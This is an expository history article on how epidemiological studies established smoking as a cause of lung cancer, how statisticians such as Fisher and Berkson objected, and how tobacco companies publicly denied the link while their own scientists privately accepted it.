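Many doctors also distrusted statistics. Berridge (2007), in *Medicine and the Public*, describes how the British researcher Ernest Kennaway pointed to cigarettes after a detailed study of post-mortem records. His work carried little weight because it consisted of statistical correlations, which few people accepted as an explanation of disease.

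### The case-control studies of 1950

In February 1947 the British government's Medical Research Council held a conference on the rise in lung cancer and agreed to start a large statistical study. Austin Bradford Hill, a professor of medical statistics in London, ran it with Richard Doll, a doctor in the council's statistical unit.

From April 1948, twenty London hospitals notified Doll and Hill of patients with cancer of the lung, stomach or bowel. Four almoners (hospital social workers) visited the patients and asked them all the same detailed questions about smoking. For every lung cancer patient, they interviewed a patient without cancer who was of the same sex, about the same age and usually in the same hospital. Doll and Hill counted as a smoker anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year. Their final comparison included 649 men and 60 women with lung cancer,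 and the same numbers without cancer. The table shows how much the men had been smoking before they fell ill, with pipe tobacco converted into cigarettes.

| Cigarettes a day | Men with lung cancer | Men without cancer | Lung cancer patients per 100 comparison patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 2 | 27 | 7 |
| 1–4 | 33 | 55 | 60 |
| 5–14 | 250 | 293 | 85 |
| 15–24 | 196 | 190 | 103 |
| 25–49 | 136 | 71 | 192 |
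| 50 or more | 32 | 13 | 246 |

If smoking had nothing to do with lung cancer, the last column would be close to 100 in every row. The odds ratio for smokers against non-smokers is about 14. In 1951, the American statistician Jerome Cornfield became the first to show how to interpret such a figure as a relative risk. The ratio is imprecise because only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers. The steady increase from light to heavy smokers is better evidence because it does not depend on those two men.

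The interviewers nearly always knew which patients had lung cancer, so they might have questioned those patients harder about cigarettes. Doll and Hill checked for this bias by looking at 209 other patients whom the interviewers had believed to have lung cancer, but whose doctors later ruled it out. Only 8% of these patients reported smoking 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 25% of those who really had lung cancer and 10% of everyone else. If the interviewers had exaggerated the smoking of patients they thought had lung cancer, they would have exaggerated it for the misdiagnosed patients too.

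Lung cancer patients might also have overstated how much they smoked because they blamed smoking for their symptoms. But people with other chest diseases had the same reason to do so, and their answers were much like those of patients with illnesses outside the chest. Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was an important factor in producing lung cancer. They considered whether something might cause people both to smoke and to develop cancer decades later, but could not think of anything that would.

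Ernst Wynder, an American medical student, had begun a similar study after watching the autopsy of a lung cancer patient whose widow said he smoked two packs a day. He persuaded Evarts Graham, a distinguished chest surgeon and heavy smoker, to work with him. They found that 51.2% of 605 men with the main types of lung cancer smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19.1% of other hospital patients of similar ages. Among the men with cancer, 1.3% smoked less than one cigarette a day, compared with 14.6% of the other patients.

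Researchers published five case-control studies of smoking and lung cancer within nine months in 1950, but most doctors were unconvinced. Thun attributes this partly to the unfamiliar method. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* had hesitated to print a smaller study by Morton Levin, and accepted it only after receiving Wynder and Graham's. Most doctors and scientists also smoked, including Graham, who gave it up in 1951 and died of lung cancer in 1957. Doll thought smoking was so common that people had stopped seeing it as a possible danger.

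### Cohort studies and painted mice

Doll and Hill next began a cohort study. In 1951 they wrote to about 60,000 British doctors to ask about their smoking, then tracked deaths among the roughly 40,000 who replied. In their 1956 report, the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 7 per 100,000 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among men who smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day.

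In the United States, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society enrolled 187,783 men aged 50 to 69 through the society's volunteers. After 44 months, cigarette smokers had died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of men who had never smoked. In both studies the men had described their smoking before anyone knew who would develop lung cancer, so neither faulty memories nor biased interviewers could explain the difference.

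Meanwhile Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger had tested tobacco tar on animals. Other researchers had done this earlier, but critics objected that they had burned the tobacco at unrealistic temperatures, so Graham designed a machine that smoked cigarettes roughly as a person would. The team painted the tar on the skin of mice and reported in 1953 that many of them had developed cancer. According to Thun, their experiments over the next few years produced tumours in about half of the mice, after an average of 71 weeks of painting. The experiments showed that something in cigarette smoke could cause cancer, but mouse skin is very different from a human lung, and the doses were high.

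Cox (2004) notes that researchers have often established a cause through a series of different kinds of study. Together, these studies can be convincing even if each is weak, because each result multiplies the odds. Suppose a doctor in 1950 thinks the odds are 10 to 1 against smoking causing lung cancer. If the case-control results are ten times as likely if smoking causes lung cancer as if it doesn't, the doctor should regard the odds as even. If the cohort results are four times as likely and the mouse results three times as likely, the odds become 12 to 1 in favour (4 × 3). Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, points out that Cornfield and his co-authors reasoned informally in much this way.

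Multiplying like this is valid only if the pieces of evidence would fail for different reasons. A twentieth hospital study with the same weakness as the first nineteen adds very little. Case-control studies can be biased by how patients remember their smoking, while cohort studies avoid this problem by recording smoking habits before people get sick. But if some people inherit both a taste for cigarettes and a tendency to develop lung cancer, both kinds of study would give the same misleading result. The mouse experiments avoided this second problem because the experimenters chose which mice got the tar.

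### The objections of Fisher and Berkson

The most famous critic was Ronald Fisher, who had founded much of modern statistics and introduced random assignment into agricultural experiments. When the *British Medical Journal* called for a publicity campaign against smoking in 1957, Fisher replied with a series of letters and lectures. He agreed that Doll and Hill had made a good case for further investigation, but not that they had settled the question.

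In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, Fisher (1958) considered three explanations for the association between smoking and lung cancer: smoking may cause cancer, early cancer may cause smoking, or something else may cause both. Random assignment rules out the last two, because only chance decides who smokes. Fisher accepted that nobody could order a thousand teenagers to smoke thirty cigarettes a day. He thought researchers should therefore work much harder to exclude the other explanations, and complained that they had mostly repeated the same kind of study.

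Fisher took seriously the idea that early cancer might cause people to smoke. A tumour takes years to develop, and he suggested that the slight irritation it caused might lead people to seek comfort in cigarettes. This was his weaker suggestion, since most smokers start decades before they fall ill.

Fisher thought a shared genetic cause of smoking and lung cancer was more likely. Different strains of mice get different cancers at different rates, so if smokers and non-smokers differed genetically, one would expect their cancer rates to differ too. To find out whether genes affect smoking, he compared identical twins, who have the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959) reported on 51 pairs of identical male twins and 31 fraternal pairs from Germany. Smoking habits clearly differed in 24%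 of the identical pairs and 52% of the fraternal pairs.

A critic suggested that identical twins might have similar smoking habits because they copy each other more than fraternal twins do. Fisher then obtained British data, mostly on female twins, that included 27 identical pairs raised apart from birth or soon after. Smoking habits were similar in 23 of these pairs, compared with 21 of 26 identical pairs raised together. Fisher had good evidence that genes influence smoking, but none that the same genes cause lung cancer.

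The evidence Fisher raised that was most awkward for Doll and Hill came from their own study. If smoke causes cancer in the lungs, people who inhale it should be at greater risk. But 61.6% of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67.2% of the other smokers. Fisher obtained the original counts and compared men who smoked similar amounts. If inhaling made no difference, about 445 of the men with cancer should have been inhalers, but only about 400 were. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a hundred times. Fisher wrote that anyone who believed cigarettes caused lung cancer should also believe that inhaling prevented it.

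Fisher was unfair to suggest that Doll and Hill had played this result down. In their 1950 paper, they called it anomalous and said it was more reasonable to accept it than to assume that patients had misunderstood the question. They also found that the difference disappeared when they compared the lung cancer patients with all the other patients, allowing for age and sex. But Fisher was right to complain that they had left inhaling out of their questionnaire for doctors. Later researchers who asked about it generally found higher risks among people who inhaled.

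He also argued that smoking could not explain the rise in lung cancer, because the disease was increasing faster among men while smoking had increased mainly among women. He overlooked the long delay between starting to smoke and falling ill. Doll and Hill had already noted that most women old enough to get lung cancer had never smoked or had started only recently. Women's death rates from lung cancer rose steeply in later decades.

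Fisher was a paid consultant to the British tobacco manufacturers during the controversy. The payments are a reason to check his arguments carefully, but they do not show that he was wrong.

Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, focused on how researchers chose their subjects. In 1946 he had shown that two unrelated conditions can appear linked among hospital patients because each is a separate reason for admission. For example, suppose smoking is unrelated to lung cancer and hernia, and half the people with each disease smoke. Half the people with lung cancer go to hospital for it, and 90% of people with hernia do. In addition, 30% of all smokers go to hospital for bronchitis, whatever else they have.

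| Invented example | Smokers with the disease | Smokers in hospital | Non-smokers with the disease | Non-smokers in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 500 | 325 | 500 | 250 |
| Hernia | 500 | 465 | 500 | 450 |

Anyone who compared the hospital patients would calculate an odds ratio of about 1.3 and might conclude that smoking was dangerous, so Berkson had identified a real bias. But even if bronchitis put every smoker in hospital, the odds ratio in this example would reach only 1.8, whereas Doll and Hill had found an odds ratio of 14.

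The cohort studies did not use hospital patients, but Berkson thought selection could distort them too. Seriously ill people tend not to join a study. If more sick non-smokers than sick smokers stayed out, the non-smokers who joined would appear unusually healthy. Smokers also died more often of so many different diseases that he suspected a general difference between them and non-smokers. According to *Diagnosis* (2022), he still rejected the statistical evidence after the Surgeon General's 1964 report.

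### Cornfield's reply

In 1959 Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues answered the critics one by one in *Smoking and lung cancer*. Two of the co-authors, Hammond and Wynder, had done some of the original research, so they were partly defending their own work.

Researchers answered Berkson's point about selection by looking at when people died. If sick non-smokers had stayed out of a cohort study, the remaining non-smokers would have a low death rate at first, but this advantage would fade as they too became ill. Instead, the link between smoking and lung cancer grew stronger as the study went on. The researchers also saw nothing odd in one exposure causing several diseases, since tobacco smoke is a mixture of many substances and London's 1952 smog had increased deaths from more than one cause.

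Fisher's genetic theory was harder to answer because he had not named a gene that anyone could measure. Cornfield instead worked out what any such hidden factor would have to be like. Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that the factor multiplies the risk of lung cancer by R. Call the share of smokers who have the factor p₁ and the share of non-smokers who have it p₀. Smokers would then appear to have this relative risk:

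(1 + p₁(R − 1)) ÷ (1 + p₀(R − 1))

If the factor is more common among smokers than non-smokers, the relative risk for smokers is always less than p₁ ÷ p₀, however large R becomes. Suppose 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the factor, making it nine times as common among smokers. If it multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 20, the relative risk for smokers is 18.1 ÷ 2.9, or about 6.2. If it multiplies the risk by 100, the relative risk rises to about 8.3, still below 9.

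Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. If smoking did no harm and a hidden factor explained this difference, that factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and raise the risk of lung cancer at least ninefold by itself. Since no more than 100% of smokers could have it, at most one in nine non-smokers could. For the heaviest smokers, who had about 60 times the risk, the limit would be one in 60 non-smokers. Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that nobody had found or even suggested such a powerful factor.

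The statistician Milo Schield says that Fisher never replied to this argument. The argument shifted the burden of proof, because critics could no longer just mention genes and had to name a factor that was common enough among smokers, and dangerous enough, to explain the link. But it did not prove that no such factor existed. The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, whom Schield quotes, says that people have since misused the argument to dismiss all small relative risks. A small relative risk is easier to explain by a confounder, but it can still reflect a real effect.

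Geneticists later found that Fisher was partly right. In 2008 several teams reported a common variant on chromosome 15 that is linked to both heavier smoking and lung cancer. But each copy raises the risk of lung cancer by only about 30%, and much of that effect probably comes from the extra smoking. In 2017 Jacob Hjelmborg and colleagues published a better version of Fisher's twin comparison, using pairs of identical twins in the Nordic countries in which only one twin smoked. The smokers had about five times the lung cancer rate of their twins, though they had the same genes.

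### The official reports

British ministers accepted the evidence gradually. In 1954 the health minister told Parliament that there was a connection between smoking and lung cancer, but not a simple one. In June 1957 the Medical Research Council published its own statement on the link, and the government supported Doll and Hill's conclusions without reservation for the first time.

In 1957 a study group that included members of the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute concluded that the evidence established smoking as a cause of lung cancer "beyond a reasonable doubt". That July, the U.S. Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, announced more cautiously that excessive smoking was one of the causes. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which the cigarette companies funded, replied that statistics could not prove cause and effect. In 1959 Burney called smoking the principal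 cause of the increase in lung cancer.

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for British doctors, turned down a request in 1956 to make a statement on smoking. Berridge writes that the college's president thought doctors already knew about the research, and that he doubted the college should advise the public. His successor, Robert Platt, disagreed and set up a committee in 1959. The committee decided to write for the public and to leave air pollution for a separate report, partly because people could avoid smoking but not polluted air.

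The college's report, published in March 1962, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer and suggested measures such as higher taxes and restrictions on advertising. At the press conference, a reporter pointed out that the risk of lung cancer for heavy smokers aged 55 was only one in 23. Platt asked the reporter whether he would fly with an airline if one in 23 of its planes crashed. Within about eighteen months the college had sold more than 33,000 copies in Britain.

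In the United States, four health organisations wrote to President Kennedy in 1961 asking for a commission on smoking. Luther Terry, who had succeeded Burney as Surgeon General, appointed a committee to review the evidence. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) describes how he tried to choose members whom no one could accuse of bias. He started with about 150 scientists who had taken no public position on smoking. Medical organisations, government agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, could each strike out any name without giving a reason. Only one of the ten people he chose was an epidemiologist.

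The committee's report, the Public Health Service's *Smoking and Health*, came out in January 1964. Its members had set out five criteria for judging whether an association was causal:

- Consistency: different studies find the same association.
- Strength: the relative risk is large.
- Specificity: the exposure is linked mainly to this disease.
- Temporal relationship: the exposure comes before the disease.
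- Coherence: the association fits everything else that is known, such as trends over time, the effects of heavier smoking and the biology of the disease.

The committee could not apply these criteria mechanically. Specificity was hard to apply to smoking, which was linked to so many diseases, but the members argued that lung cancer met the test because its link with smoking was much stronger than the others. They gave the most space to coherence. Lung cancer was more common in countries where people smoked more, and deaths from it had risen after cigarettes became popular during the First World War. In autopsies of 402 men, pathologists had found more abnormal cells in the airways of those who had smoked more.

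Evidence from animals was weaker. In ten studies, researchers had applied tobacco tar to the lungs or windpipes of animals, with negative or uncertain results. The committee dismissed two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths among tobacco workers. The company had compared its workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and had not recorded which workers smoked.

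To show how strong the human evidence was, Parascandola and colleagues later pooled the case-control studies that the committee had cited. The 25 studies of lung cancer gave an overall odds ratio of 5.43, with a plausible range of 4.82 to 6.11. The committee had combined the seven cohort studies and found that smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. The table compares these results with those for three other cancers.

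| Cancer | Pooled odds ratio, case-control studies | Mortality ratio, seven cohort studies | Verdict in 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 5.43 | 10.8 | Smoking is a cause |
| Larynx | 4.52 | 5.4 | Smoking is a cause |
| Oesophagus | 2.38 | 3.4 | Not established |
| Bladder | 2.28 | 1.9 | Not established |

The pooled odds ratio for lung cancer is lower than the cohort figure, probably because many comparison patients were in hospital with other diseases that smoking causes. This would make smokers too common in the comparison groups. Berkson's concern about hospital patients was therefore reasonable, but here the bias probably made smoking seem less dangerous than it was.

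The committee's conclusions about lung and laryngeal cancer applied to men, because there was much less evidence on women. Researchers have since established that smoking also causes cancer of the oesophagus and bladder, so the committee erred by claiming too little. The overall hazards were larger than anyone knew in 1964. Jha (2020), in *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, estimates that people who start smoking early in adult life and never stop lose about ten years of life. Those who quit before 40 avoid nearly all the extra risk.

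### When did scientists agree?

Most specialists had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer several years before the Surgeon General's report of 1964, to which people often date the agreement. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, considers that scientists reliably established the link during the 1950s. The historian Robert Proctor also dates its recognition to the 1940s and 1950s, when evidence from population studies, animal experiments, pathology and chemistry all supported it.

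Historians disagree about when scientists reached a consensus, partly because they consider different groups. Cancer epidemiologists had largely agreed by 1957, but Proctor reports that in 1960 only about a third of American doctors thought the case against cigarettes was established. Some historians emphasise that epidemiological methods were still new, and that scientists in other disciplines did not understand them well and demanded an unusually high standard of proof. On that view, the 1964 Surgeon General's report mattered because it persuaded people outside epidemiology.

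The fairest date for a consensus among researchers competent in the field is between 1957 and 1959. A small minority of competent critics remained, including Fisher and Berkson, but they had not found a hidden factor that could explain the results. The date has mattered in court, where cigarette companies have argued that they were taking part in a genuine scientific debate until 1964.

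## What did the cigarette companies know, and what did they tell the public?

Chemists at the cigarette companies read the same studies as researchers elsewhere, and during the 1950s some of them concluded that smoking probably causes lung cancer. Their employers told the public until the late 1990s that nobody had proved it. Lawsuits eventually made millions of pages of internal papers public, so anyone can now compare the companies' private and public statements, though it is harder to establish which executives believed their own denials.

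### Private and public statements

In 1953 Claude Teague, a young chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the research on smoking and cancer for the company, citing 78 papers. He concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between long, heavy smoking and lung cancer. He called the animal experiments inconclusive, but thought they suggested that tobacco contained cancer-causing substances. This was a fair summary at the time, before any cohort study had published results.

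Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, analysed smoke from Camel cigarettes and reported in 1956 that it contained several polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a family of compounds that includes known carcinogens. He said the company needed to remove nearly all of them. In 1959 he wrote of a "distinct possibility" that they caused cancer in the human airways. By 1962 he considered the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence in their favour "scant".

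Reynolds had left much of its data on carcinogens in smoke unpublished. In his 1962 report, which SourceWatch's *1962 Analysis of the Smoking and Health Problem* quotes, Rodgman asked how the company could maintain that smoke did not cause disease and still justify withholding data because they might hurt its business.

Other companies received similar advice. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist reported on a visit to leading researchers in the United States and Canada, some of whom worked for the industry. All but one believed that smoking causes lung cancer. The scientist defined a cause broadly, as any chain of events in which smoking is an indispensable link, and wrote that only Berkson still seemed to doubt the statistics. In 1961 the consulting firm Arthur D. Little told Liggett & Myers that cigarette tobacco contained materials that cause cancer, promote cancer or are poisonous.

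The companies first set out their public position on January 4, 1954, in a full-page advertisement titled "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers." It ran in 448 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million people. The companies said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were not harmful to health. They also promised to pay for research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC).

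The table sets private and public statements from the same years side by side.

| Date | Inside the industry | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Teague, Reynolds: clinical studies tend to confirm the link with lung cancer | Paul Hahn, president of American Tobacco: no proof that tobacco has given anyone lung cancer |
| 1956–57 | Rodgman, Reynolds: the company needs to remove hydrocarbons from Camel smoke | George Weissman, Philip Morris: not "one shred of conclusive evidence" for the link |
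| 1958–59 | British American Tobacco report: nearly all the scientists visited think smoking causes lung cancer | Lewis Gruber, chairman of Lorillard: he believes in the innocence of the company's products |
| 1961 | Consultants to Liggett: tobacco contains cancer-causing materials | Tobacco Institute: nobody is more interested than the industry in finding out the facts |
| 1962–63 | Rodgman, Reynolds: the evidence against cigarettes is overwhelming | Reynolds, to a schoolteacher: medical science has not established a direct causal link with any disease |
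| 1978 | A Lorillard scientist: smoking can never be safe | Philip Morris booklet: cigarettes have never been proven unsafe |

In most of these pairs, the two statements come from different companies, so they do not show that any one speaker was lying. For instance, Liggett was not among the companies that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2006) listed as being behind the Tobacco Institute's July 1961 press release. The Reynolds pair from 1962 and 1963 is stronger evidence because both statements came from one company within about a year, but the person who answered the teacher may never have seen Rodgman's report.

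The denials continued long after the Surgeon General's 1964 report. Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, said on television in 1971 that the company did not believe cigarettes were hazardous. In 1990 Reynolds wrote to an elementary school principal that scientists did not know what caused the diseases associated with smoking, and encouraged the principal to share this with the pupils. The heads of the main companies told a congressional subcommittee in April 1994 that nobody had proved that smoking causes cancer, and that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In 1998 Geoffrey Bible, then chairman of Philip Morris, said he did not know whether anyone had died from smoking.

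In October 1999 Philip Morris announced on its website that there was an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer and other serious diseases. Many readers took this as a confession. When a shareholder described it that way, the company denied, in a letter sent on its behalf to the US financial regulator in February 2000, that the website was a public admission that cigarettes cause illness. The company had acknowledged the consensus without saying that it agreed. Liggett had already admitted that smoking causes cancer, and by 2005 all the big American manufacturers accepted it.

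### How the documents came out

In May 1994 an anonymous sender mailed a box of internal papers from Brown & Williamson, an American subsidiary of British American Tobacco, to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Merrell Williams, who had worked for a law firm that represented the company, had secretly copied thousands of pages. Brown & Williamson sued the university to get the papers back and lost. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced a series of articles based on these papers, others obtained from Congress, and the private files of a former British American Tobacco officer.

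Much larger releases of company documents followed when American states sued the companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers on public health insurance. Each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, and the states had enough money and staff to press these demands. In Minnesota, the companies tried to withhold many documents by claiming they were confidential communications with their lawyers. The court ordered them to hand over thousands of these because it found evidence that they had used the lawyers to hide research. When the companies settled with the states in 1998, they agreed to make the documents from these cases public.

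The University of California, San Francisco, later gathered the papers into a searchable online archive. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict*, the formerly secret material came to over 50 million pages by the time the federal government's case went to trial. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al* reports that the court in that case ordered the companies to keep publishing documents from American smoking lawsuits for another 15 years.

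### What does it mean for a company to know something?

The federal government sued the cigarette companies in 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress had written mainly to fight organised crime. To prove fraud, it had to show that the companies had intended to deceive, not just that they had been wrong. The companies set out their defence in Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005).

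The companies' first argument was that the science was unsettled until 1964. Lewis Robbins, the chief of cancer control at the Public Health Service, concluded in 1961 that there was no proof smoking caused lung cancer. Four section chiefs at the National Cancer Institute, including the head of epidemiology, thought that only experiments could settle the matter. According to the brief, the historian Allan Brandt, who testified for the government, agreed that scientists with no ties to the industry still disputed the question.

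Some of these dissenters were specialists, which makes it harder to date the consensus to the late 1950s. But they mostly doubted that population studies could prove a cause without experiments. The companies had told the public that there was no good evidence of a link at all, which was much more reassuring.

The companies defended what they said after 1964 by arguing that disagreeing with a consensus is not fraud. They added that the government had found no case after 1984 in which they had volunteered an opinion on whether smoking causes disease. That claim is hard to reconcile with advertisements Reynolds placed in major newspapers and magazines in 1985, which described the controversy over smoking and health as still open.

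The cigarette companies' most important argument was that the employees who thought smoking caused disease were not the ones responsible for publicly denying it. The companies said the government would have to show that the people who made the denials did not believe them.

The Department of Justice's *Post-Trial Brief of the United States of America* argued that a company has the combined knowledge of its employees. On that view, if a chemist reports that smoke contains carcinogens, and a publicist who never sees the report tells a newspaper that nobody has found any, the company has knowingly said something false, even though neither employee lied. The companies objected in their *Response and Reply Brief for Defendants-Appellants* that nobody can infer an intent to defraud this way. They had a point, because people who say "the company knew" usually mean that someone in charge knew, and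 a laboratory memorandum alone cannot show that.

Evidence about senior people is harder to interpret. In late 1982 and early 1983, Reynolds executives exchanged memos about Robert DiMarco, the vice-president in charge of research. The government said that DiMarco had accepted that smoking causes disease and that colleagues had set out to "re-educate" him. One of those colleagues called this nonsense and testified that he had worried about whether the company could support advertising claims that one cigarette was safer than another. DiMarco denied that the legal department had any control over his work.

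*Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* infers what the companies believed from how they behaved. Brown & Williamson's lawyers steered scientists away from certain lines of research. The paper argues that if the company had thought cigarettes were harmless, it would not have worried that new studies would help its opponents. This is suggestive, but a company that believed its product was safe might also avoid studies while facing lawsuits, because some would wrongly suggest harm. Rodgman's complaint about unpublished data is better evidence, since Reynolds already had those results.

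The companies' claim that they were sincere is most plausible for 1953 and 1954. Edwin Jacob, a lawyer who represented the industry, said that many officials in 1953 thought the charge against cigarettes was unsubstantiated and would eventually be proved false. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but many doctors were also unconvinced at the time. In 1954 Weissman promised that Philip Morris would "stop business tomorrow" if it knew its product was harmful, which would have been rash if he privately expected the charge to be proved.

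Other papers from those months show that people in the industry were taking seriously the possibility that cigarettes caused cancer. *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the companies' appeal, quotes a planning memorandum in which their public relations firm wrote that the manufacturers had agreed not to claim that filters or anything else made a brand less likely to cause "you-know-what". A research director was also quoted in 1953 as saying how wonderful it would be to produce the first "cancer-free cigarette". Neither remark proves that the speaker thought cigarettes caused cancer.

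### Who chose the famous documents?

Most of the well-known documents are famous because lawyers suing the companies picked them out. Connecticut's lawyers, for example, compiled 116 documents under the title "Statement of Defendants' Misrepresentations", which public health researchers later used. A few dozen incriminating pages from an archive of millions are weak evidence of what most employees thought.

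Quotations can also leave out important qualifications. People who cite the 1958 British American Tobacco report often omit its broad definition of a cause. Rodgman wrote that Reynolds had withheld data because they concerned carcinogens "or patentable material", but SourceWatch's extract omits the last three words. This omission makes little difference, because Rodgman's question was specifically about the carcinogens. The companies complained that the government's use of a 1969 Brown & Williamson memorandum on doubt ignored a passage about sticking to well-documented facts.

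However, the companies had their own files and a strong reason to search them for papers that would help their case. They had ample opportunity to present such papers at the federal trial, which lasted nine months and included 84 witnesses in court and almost 14,000 exhibits. The surviving record may also make the companies look better than the complete record would, since the government presented evidence that employees and lawyers had destroyed documents.

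### The case of nicotine

In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer, wrote that nicotine is addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. Because Yeaman was a senior officer, his memorandum is better evidence of what the company's leadership knew than a junior chemist's report would be. He was less direct about cancer, which he listed among the harms he assumed the Surgeon General's committee would attribute to cigarettes.

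The companies had a better defence on addiction than on cancer, because the official definition of addiction had changed. In 1964 the Surgeon General classed smoking as a habit, partly because it does not intoxicate people or lead to antisocial behaviour. The 1988 report no longer required either effect. It called a drug addictive if people use it compulsively, it affects the mind, and its effects encourage them to keep taking it. Philip Morris USA and the other defendants argued that the Surgeon General had made the change for policy reasons. They quoted Jack Henningfield, who helped write the 1988 report, as saying at the time that the public would take "dependence" to mean something milder than "addiction".

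This could excuse a company for not calling nicotine addictive before 1988, but it does not explain the companies' other behaviour. Victor DeNoble, a Philip Morris scientist, found in the early 1980s that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine. Philip Morris stopped him from publishing the results and closed the laboratory in 1984. The D.C. Circuit described evidence that the companies had designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to keep people smoking, but publicly denied controlling the dose.

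### The judge's findings

Kessler (2006) decided *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* without a jury, in a 1,653-page ruling (Los Angeles Times, *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*). She accepted part of the companies' history, agreeing that scientists had not reached a consensus between 1953 and 1964. In her view, the Surgeon General's 1964 report represented one.

But she also found that the companies had recognised the growing evidence internally before 1964, and that in the 1950s they began a joint campaign to deny and distort the link between smoking and disease. This finding makes the exact date of the consensus less important than the companies suggested. Before 1964 they could honestly have told smokers that the evidence was worrying but incomplete, which is roughly what Teague had told Reynolds in 1953.

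Kessler concluded that the companies had committed fraud by falsely denying that smoking causes disease and that nicotine is addictive, and by suppressing research. She rejected the government's accusation that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

The appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2009. It doubted that a court could find a company intended to deceive by combining what different employees knew, but left that question open. It held that the evidence allowed the judge to infer that the executives who made the false statements knew they were false. In its petition to the Supreme Court, R.J. Reynolds (2010) still argued that nobody had identified an individual who said something they believed was untrue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010.

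Historians can check whether the cigarette companies kept their promises, though they can't prove what each executive believed in 1954. In 1955 Clarence Cook Little, scientific director of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, was asked on television what would happen if research found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes. He said the finding would be made public immediately and as broadly as possible. In 1956 a chemist at Reynolds, one of the companies funding the committee, identified suspected carcinogens in Camel smoke. In 1962 he complained that much of the data was still unpublished.

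## How did the cigarette companies use research funding to create doubt?

The committee that Little directed began as a public relations plan. The cigarette makers used it for more than forty years to pay university scientists for research that was mostly sound but had little to do with whether smoking causes disease. The companies pointed to this research as a sign that the question was still open.

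### The Plaza Hotel meeting

On December 14, 1953, the heads of the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Wynder and Graham's mouse experiments were in the news, and cigarette sales and share prices had fallen. Paul Hahn of American Tobacco called the meeting, and only Liggett declined to come. The executives had avoided meeting since 1939 because of a price-fixing case, but they now feared the cancer research more than another antitrust charge.

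This account comes from *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D*, the historian's testimony in the U.S. Department of Justice's racketeering case. Brandt was the government's expert, so his conclusions are those of one side. But he relied heavily on the papers of John Hill, whose public relations firm, Hill and Knowlton, advised the companies at the Plaza and for years afterwards.

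The executives first proposed a "Tobacco Industry Committee for Public Information" to defend their product. Hill doubted that this would work, because companies that merely called the danger unproven would look self-interested. He suggested that they sponsor new research and put "research" in the committee's name. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that supporting science was better than shunning it. They agreed to his programme the next day and approved the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) on December 28.

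In an early assessment, Hill's staff wrote that their clients had only one problem, "confidence, and how to establish it". They also warned the companies not to hint that one brand was less risky than another. The companies had used such hints to sell cigarettes for years, but the hints implied that other brands were dangerous.

The day after the Plaza meeting, Timothy Hartnett, the president of Brown & Williamson, wrote that cancer research could be only "half an answer" and that the other half was public relations, which he called "basically a selling tool". He expected that handling "significantly negative research results" would be one of the hardest problems. In 1954 he became the TIRC's first chairman.

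The companies set up their own body to fund research, which gave them control over it. Many researchers had urged them to give the money to the National Cancer Institute, the American Cancer Society or the National Research Council instead, because the public would believe only an independent assessment.

### The Frank Statement

Hill and Knowlton executives wrote the "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", the advertisement that announced the TIRC in January 1954. *Jan. 4, 1954*, a document in the online tobacco archive, reproduces the text. The sponsors, who included growers' and warehouse associations as well as manufacturers, made these promises:

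- They would treat people's health as "paramount to every other consideration in our business".
- They would cooperate closely with public health officials.
- They would help to pay for research "into all phases of tobacco use and health".
- A scientist of "unimpeachable integrity and national repute" would take charge of the research, with advice from a board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry".

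The sponsors were more careful about the science, attributing their main points to unnamed "distinguished authorities". These authorities had supposedly said that lung cancer had many possible causes, that experts disagreed about which was responsible, and that nobody had proved cigarettes were a cause. In January 1954 the first point was true and the second was defensible.

The companies also argued that the statistics could apply "with equal force" to many other aspects of modern life. This was a reasonable objection to national figures but a poor one to the case-control studies, since no one had found another habit that was so much more common among the lung cancer patients.

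### How the committee worked

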